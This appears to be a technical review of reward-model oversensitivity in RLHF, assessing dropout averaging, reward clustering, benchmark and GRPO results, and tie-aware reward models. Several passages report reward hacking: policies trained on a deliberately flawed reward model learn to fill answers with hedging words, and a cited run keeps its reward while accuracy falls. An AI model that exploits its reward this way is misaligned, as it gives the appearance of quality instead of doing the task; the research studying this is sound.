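*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations with a gold reward. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold reward, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Restarting the policy from its original model each round was the most robust option, although it limited how far the policy could improve. The simulations treated the gold reward as the truth, so they could not test whether retraining removes errors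 that human raters share.

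## Averaging dropout samples, and using their spread to declare ties

Viswanathan and colleagues averaged several dropout scores for each response, but the average did not beat the raw score on a benchmark. They also used the spread of those scores to decide which responses should get the same reward, and this often trained better policies than the raw score. However, their experiments do not show that this method needs dropout.

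### The average against the raw score

The test used the Ties part of RewardBench 2, which has about 100 questions, many with several correct answers. Four open reward models (Skywork V1, Skywork V2, GRM and ArmoRM) each scored every answer four times with a dropout rate of 0.02, and each model's four scores for an answer were averaged.

Their main measure is a combined score that averages how often a correct answer clearly outscores a wrong one and how often two equally good answers get nearly the same score. The benchmark's own score gives 60% of the weight to the share of questions on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The other 40% goes to the share on which the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the range of scores among the correct answers.

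| Reward model | Combined score, raw | Combined score, averaged | Benchmark score, raw | Benchmark score, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 48.8 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 64.2 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

Averaging made no real difference to the combined score for three of the reward models, given standard deviations of 0.7 or 0.8 points. This is expected, because averaging dropout scores tends to return the raw score. But GRM lost almost 6 points. Dropout in deeper layers could have shifted its average scores, or the noise left after four passes could be large compared with the gaps between its scores. The paper does not investigate the cause.

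The paper calls this method "Ensemble" and cites Eisenstein and colleagues, but their ensembles consisted of separately trained models. Here, one reward model produced all four scores, so the result is evidence against averaging dropout samples, not against ensembles.

It is also only a benchmark result. The policies in the paper were trained on raw scores, discretized scores or, in one experiment, clipped scores. None was trained on the averaged score, even in the appendices, which contain proofs and a benchmark test of the number of dropout passes.

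### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the real problem is oversensitivity, which means giving different scores to equally good answers. They split the quality of a reward model into two parts:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity.

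Continuous scores are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers rescale the scores for each prompt and count gaps smaller than 10% of their range as ties. In the Wimbledon example, the correct answers Djokovic and Farah scored −1.3 and −19.3, and the wrong answer Sock scored −18.8. The range is 18 points, so gaps below 1.8 are ties. Djokovic beats Sock, but Farah ties with Sock, so discriminative ability on these three answers is 50%. Djokovic and Farah are the only equally good pair, and their scores are 18 points apart, so specificity is 0%.

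Most benchmarks test only discriminative ability. On the Ties questions, the raw scores reached 93% to 99% on this measure but only 35% to 45% on specificity.

These specificity figures depend on the assumption that all wrong answers to a question are equally bad. Roger Federer lost the 2019 Wimbledon men's singles final, so naming him is arguably a smaller mistake than naming a footballer. A reward model that scores Federer higher than the footballer loses specificity for making a distinction that some raters would also make.

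Oversensitivity can become more harmful as a policy improves. Suppose hedging adds 0.4 points to any answer, and a GRPO group contains two correct answers with scores of 8.4 and 8.0 and two wrong ones with scores of 1.4 and 1.0. After normalization, the training values are about 1.06, 0.94, −0.94 and −1.06, so hedging makes a difference of only 0.11. Once the policy answers correctly every time, the scores might be 8.4, 8.0, 8.4 and 8.0, which normalize to 1, −1, 1 and −1. Hedging then makes a difference of 2, more than 17 times as large.

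*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyzes the same effect in language models that recommend lists of items. One possible reward is a fraction, the share of people who named an item. If a group's lists hit only items named by the same one person out of 40, that single vote can produce as large a training signal as an item that all 40 named. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. The single-vote example is a worst case, though. With list length also controlled, the fractional reward trained a 2-billion-parameter model about as well as the 0/1 reward.

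### What rounding can do in theory

The proposed remedy is discretization, which replaces the continuous scores with a few ranked groups and gives every response in a group the same reward. Viswanathan and colleagues first analyze a simple case in which every response is either correct or wrong.

Suppose correct answers score 10 points higher than wrong ones on average, and each score has a random error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5. Every correct answer then beats every wrong one, so discriminative ability is perfect, but two correct answers differ by more than 2 points 64% of the time. Counting small gaps as ties cannot raise the raw reward's combined score above 83%, however large a gap is allowed. If the developer instead gives a reward of 1 to scores above the midpoint between the two averages and 0 to scores below it, both discriminative ability and specificity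 are 100%.

Real errors can be larger than half the gap. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the raw score and the halfway threshold order a correct and a wrong answer as follows:

| Reward | Correct answer higher | Tie | Wrong answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Two groups, halfway threshold | 71% | 27% | 2.5% |

The threshold turns most of the reversed rankings into ties, but also many of the correct ones. It gives two equally good answers the same reward 73% of the time. The combined score is 72%, compared with at most 68% for the raw score with any tolerance. The paper proves that the halfway threshold always improves the combined score in this model, at any noise level. The proof gives equal weight to discriminative ability and specificity, so a developer who cares more about separating good answers from bad ones could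 reach a different conclusion.

The analysis also assumes that the developer knows where to put the threshold and that errors have the same variance for every response. It supports rounding in general and does not involve dropout. Dropout's role is to help choose which scores to round together when the true averages are unknown.

### The clustering algorithm

The practical method, called reward clustering, works on the group of responses that the policy writes for one prompt.

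1. Give each response a score and run the reward model four times with dropout to estimate the spread of that score.
2. For every pair of responses, compute the probability that their scores are less than Δ points apart, where Δ is a tolerance that the developer chooses.
3. Merge responses into clusters, starting with the most probable pair. Two clusters can merge only if every pair in the result has a probability above a cutoff, p*.
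4. Rank the clusters by their mean score and use the rank as the reward, so that every response in the lowest cluster gets 1, every response in the next gets 2, and so on.

The probability comes from treating the two scores as independent and normally distributed:

P(scores within Δ) = Φ((Δ − gap)/s) − Φ((−Δ − gap)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here, gap is the difference between the two scores, σ₁ and σ₂ are their spreads, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

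For GRM, Δ is 5 and p* is 0.6. Suppose three responses score 8, 3 and 1, each with a spread of 1.5, so s is about 2.12. The gap between 3 and 1 is 2, which gives a probability of about 0.92, so those two responses merge. The probability is about 0.17 for 8 and 1, and 0.5 for 8 and 3. Both are below 0.6, so the response scoring 8 stays separate. The rewards are 2, 1 and 1.

A cluster boundary can separate two responses that are close enough to merge. If the middle score were 4 instead of 3, its probability would be 0.83 with the lowest response and 0.68 with the highest. Either pair would pass the cutoff for merging, but all three responses can't share a cluster. The algorithm merges 4 with 1, which removes a gap of 3 points and turns a gap of 4 points into a full rank.

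Ranks also discard the size of a large gap, so scores of 40 and 1 get the same two rewards as scores of 8 and 1. If every response in a group falls into one cluster, GRPO has no differences to learn from. This can be useful when the responses are equally good, but it can slow learning on hard problems where small differences mark progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends replacing pass/fail rewards with graded ones so that two wrong attempts can still get different rewards. It also warns that policies can exploit graded rewards. In one of its runs, the reward held at 0.50 while accuracy fell.

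Clustering would not fix the Wimbledon scores. With the settings for Skywork models, Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8, Djokovic and Farah are too far apart to merge. Farah and Sock would merge unless their spreads were very wide. Farah would then get the same reward as Sock, the wrong answer, instead of a lower one, and the policy would still learn to prefer Djokovic.

### Clustering on the benchmark

The table shows the effect on the Ties questions, with the raw score first and the clustered score second.

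| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Combined score | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 71.4 → 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 49.4 → 43.7 |

For every reward model, clustering improved the combined score but lowered the benchmark's own score. The benchmark's score fell mainly because a single tie between a correct and a wrong answer is enough to fail the accuracy part. For GRM, the share of questions on which every correct answer beat every wrong one fell from 83% to 35%.

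This loss would matter in best-of-n, where a tie for first place leaves the choice between a correct and a wrong answer to chance. It may matter less in training, where a tie only means the policy learns nothing from that pair. A simpler form of discretization, which splits the responses at their median score, had a combined score of only 62% to 64%, probably because the median rarely falls exactly between the correct and the wrong answers.

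The researchers chose Δ and p* for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts, with answers labeled as equally good or not. This takes little work, but with so few prompts, the chosen values could depend considerably on chance. Δ must also match the scale of the model's rewards, so it was 10 for the Skywork models and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

### A reward model with a taste for hedging

To test clustering in training, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with precise, checkable instructions. Some preference pairs contrasted a correct response with an incorrect one in the same style. In others, the two responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained one reward model on a mix with 10% hedging pairs and another on a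 mix with 20%.

Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they came to hedge heavily at the expense of the task. One policy answered a riddle with "casino" early in training but later filled its answer with "possibly". The policy trained on clustered rewards also hedged a little, but it settled on a sensible answer. Across three runs, clustering preserved instruction-following and limited the hedging.

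Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs, but failed badly when 20% were. Clipping limits the effect of extreme scores but keeps the small differences between ordinary scores, which can still reward hedging.

This experiment favors clustering in one respect, because the hedging bonus was designed to be a minor part of the reward and clustering removes differences that are small compared with Δ. Clustering would not remove the effect of a flaw worth more than Δ points, or of a smaller flaw that moves a response across a cluster boundary.

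### Policies trained on four public reward models

The larger experiment started from the same Llama model and used the four reward models from the benchmark test. The training prompts were 30,000 math and instruction-following problems and 30,000 real user requests. The researchers ran GRPO with eight responses per prompt, two KL coefficients and three random seeds. They tested the policies on GSM8K, on the harder math problems in MATH, and on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions. None of these tests uses a reward model, so a policy cannot score well by exploiting one.

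Each cell gives the result for the raw score, then for clustered rewards. The last column is the average of the other three.

| Reward model | KL coefficient | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 77.0 → 84.4 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 52.6 → 55.8 | 59.2 → 63.3 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 56.6 → 83.3 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 77.9 → 79.1 | 61.5 → 70.1 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 68.5 → 76.2 | 39.5 → 45.9 | 43.5 → 63.0 | 50.5 → 61.7 |
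| ArmoRM | 0.01 | 3.6 → 2.2 | 19.1 → 38.0 | 53.0 → 77.8 | 25.2 → 39.3 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 86.6 → 86.2 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 76.3 → 77.0 | 71.6 → 71.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 84.3 → 81.9 | 51.6 → 33.4 | 81.8 → 82.5 | 72.6 → 65.9 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 80.2 → 80.1 | 48.5 → 49.0 | 66.1 → 69.1 | 64.9 → 66.1 |
| ArmoRM | 0.05 | 15.5 → 32.2 | 20.8 → 45.1 | 60.0 → 80.0 | 32.1 → 52.4 |

Clustering had the higher average in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The paper reports 10 improvements of more than one standard deviation and no significant regressions. With three runs per method, chance alone would produce a gap of one standard deviation more than a quarter of the time. The count also depends on the exact rule. If the difference must exceed both methods' standard deviations, the table contains 12 improvements and one regression, for Skywork V2 on MATH with the weaker KL penalty.

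The largest drop is also for Skywork V2 on MATH, from 51.6 to 33.4 with the stronger KL penalty. It is not significant because the clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, one run failed because the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, which also happened to policies trained on raw scores. This fits the numbers, since two runs near 50 and one near 1 would give the same mean and standard deviation.

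A single failed run also seems to explain one of the largest gains. On GSM8K with the weaker KL penalty, Skywork V2 improved from 56.6 with raw scores to 83.3 with clustering, but the raw runs had a standard deviation of 47.7. Two raw runs near 84 and one near 1 would produce that mean and standard deviation. If so, the successful raw runs were as good as the clustered ones. Three runs per method are too few to tell whether clustering makes such failures less common.

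Policies trained on ArmoRM failed more often. With the weaker KL penalty, the clustered runs averaged only 2.2% on GSM8K. According to the paper's note about failed runs, this failure was on MATH, but the table shows 38.0% there. With the stronger penalty, the clustered runs averaged 32.2% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of 40.3, so at least one must have done very badly too, although it isn't mentioned in the note. The paper's summary columns also don't match the averages of the four reward models. For example, the raw IFEval average with the weaker penalty should be 56.8 instead of 46.7.

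### How much a stronger KL penalty achieves

Before training, the Llama model scored 77.3 on GSM8K, 47.2 on MATH and 77.5 on IFEval, for an average of 67.3. With the weaker KL penalty, every policy trained on raw scores had a lower average. Clustering raised all four averages, but only the Skywork V2 policies beat the starting model. Much of the benefit therefore came from reducing the damage done by training.

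Raising the KL coefficient to 0.05 also reduced the damage, without any discretization. For Skywork V1, Skywork V2 and GRM, the raw score with the stronger penalty beat clustering with the weaker one. With the better of the two coefficients for each method, the averages are:

| Reward model | Raw score | Clustered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 71.6 | 71.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| GRM | 64.9 | 66.1 |
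| ArmoRM | 32.1 | 52.4 |

Clustering has a large advantage only with ArmoRM, and even there the policy was worse than the starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles similarly lost most of their lead in one comparison once each method used its best KL coefficient. Two coefficients are too few to find the best setting, and clustering may still help a developer who cannot tune the penalty or wants the policy to move further. With the stronger penalty, clustering also raised IFEval scores by 3 points for GRM and 20 points for ArmoRM.

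Clustering increased the average running time of GRPO by 15%. The training system processed 64.3 prompts per minute without it and 55.8 with it.

### Is dropout doing the work?

Clustering combines a fixed tolerance, Δ, with a dropout estimate of uncertainty. Greater uncertainty makes it harder to say which response is better, but here it can only reduce the number of ties. The estimated probability that two scores are within Δ of each other is Φ((Δ − gap)/s), where s is the spread. When the gap is Δ or more, this probability is at most 0.5, so the pair can never merge with the cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8 that the researchers used. When the gap is smaller than Δ, a wider spread lowers the probability, so dropout can prevent a tie that the fixed tolerance alone would have declared.

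With Δ = 5 and p* = 0.6, the largest gap at which two responses with equal spreads still merge is:

| Spread of each score | Largest gap that still merges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 |
| Above 4.2 | None, even for identical scores |

If the reward model is very uncertain about two responses, the algorithm can give them different rewards even when their scores are the same. A rule that declared a tie whenever the gap could easily be noise would instead make ties more likely as uncertainty grew. If the spreads are small compared with Δ, dropout has almost no effect and the method reduces to merging scores less than Δ apart. The paper does not report typical spreads, so it is unclear how often dropout changed a cluster.

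Viswanathan and colleagues tested the number of dropout passes on Skywork V1. The combined score barely changed, at 70.8 with three passes, 70.9 with four, 70.7 with eight and 70.9 with twelve. They report the same pattern for the other reward models. A spread estimated from three passes has a typical error of about 50%, compared with about 21% for twelve, so a method that relied heavily on the spread should have improved with more passes.

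This test is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because its results don't match the main benchmark table. With the default four passes, the test gives a combined score of 70.9 and a specificity of 43.6, while the main table gives 74.9 and 52.5 for the same reward model and number of passes. In this test, clustering barely improved on the raw score's 70.8 and 42.4, so there was little improvement for the number of passes to affect. Different values of Δ or p* could explain the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't mention changing either.

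The paper doesn't test clustering without dropout, with every spread set to zero and Δ tuned again. If this trained equally good policies, developers could skip the dropout passes. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The policy results also come from one language model and one training algorithm, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Teaching a reward model about ties

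Another way to reduce oversensitivity is to let raters label two responses as about equally good. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such labels, because its win probabilities for the two responses add up to 1. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older statistical models that reserve some probability for a tie. In one of these, the Rao-Kupper model (1967), the first response wins with probability sigmoid(margin − α), where α sets how common ties are. With α = 1, the probability of a tie is 46% when the scores are equal and 10% when they are 3 points apart. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also applies a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes ties.

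Raters can also say how much better one response is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends the usual loss from two possible labels to several ordered ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) trains a reward model on grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The method learns thresholds that divide score differences into one zone per grade, including "approximately equal". With only one grade of preference in each direction and symmetric thresholds, this is the Rao-Kupper model. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the rater's choice about 85% of the time.

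Training on labels like these pulls together the scores of two answers marked as equal. If raters mark enough such pairs as equal, this could correct a case like the Wimbledon answers, which clustering cannot correct. But it requires new labels and retraining the reward model, whereas clustering works with any existing reward model.

The thresholds in Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinal method apply to differences between scores, and each response still gets a continuous reward. The method therefore differs from a discretized reward model, although Viswanathan and colleagues describe ordinal and discretized reward models as structurally identical. Two responses in the "approximately equal" zone can score 2.0 and 2.3, and GRPO would still push the policy towards the higher one unless the developer also rounds the scores.
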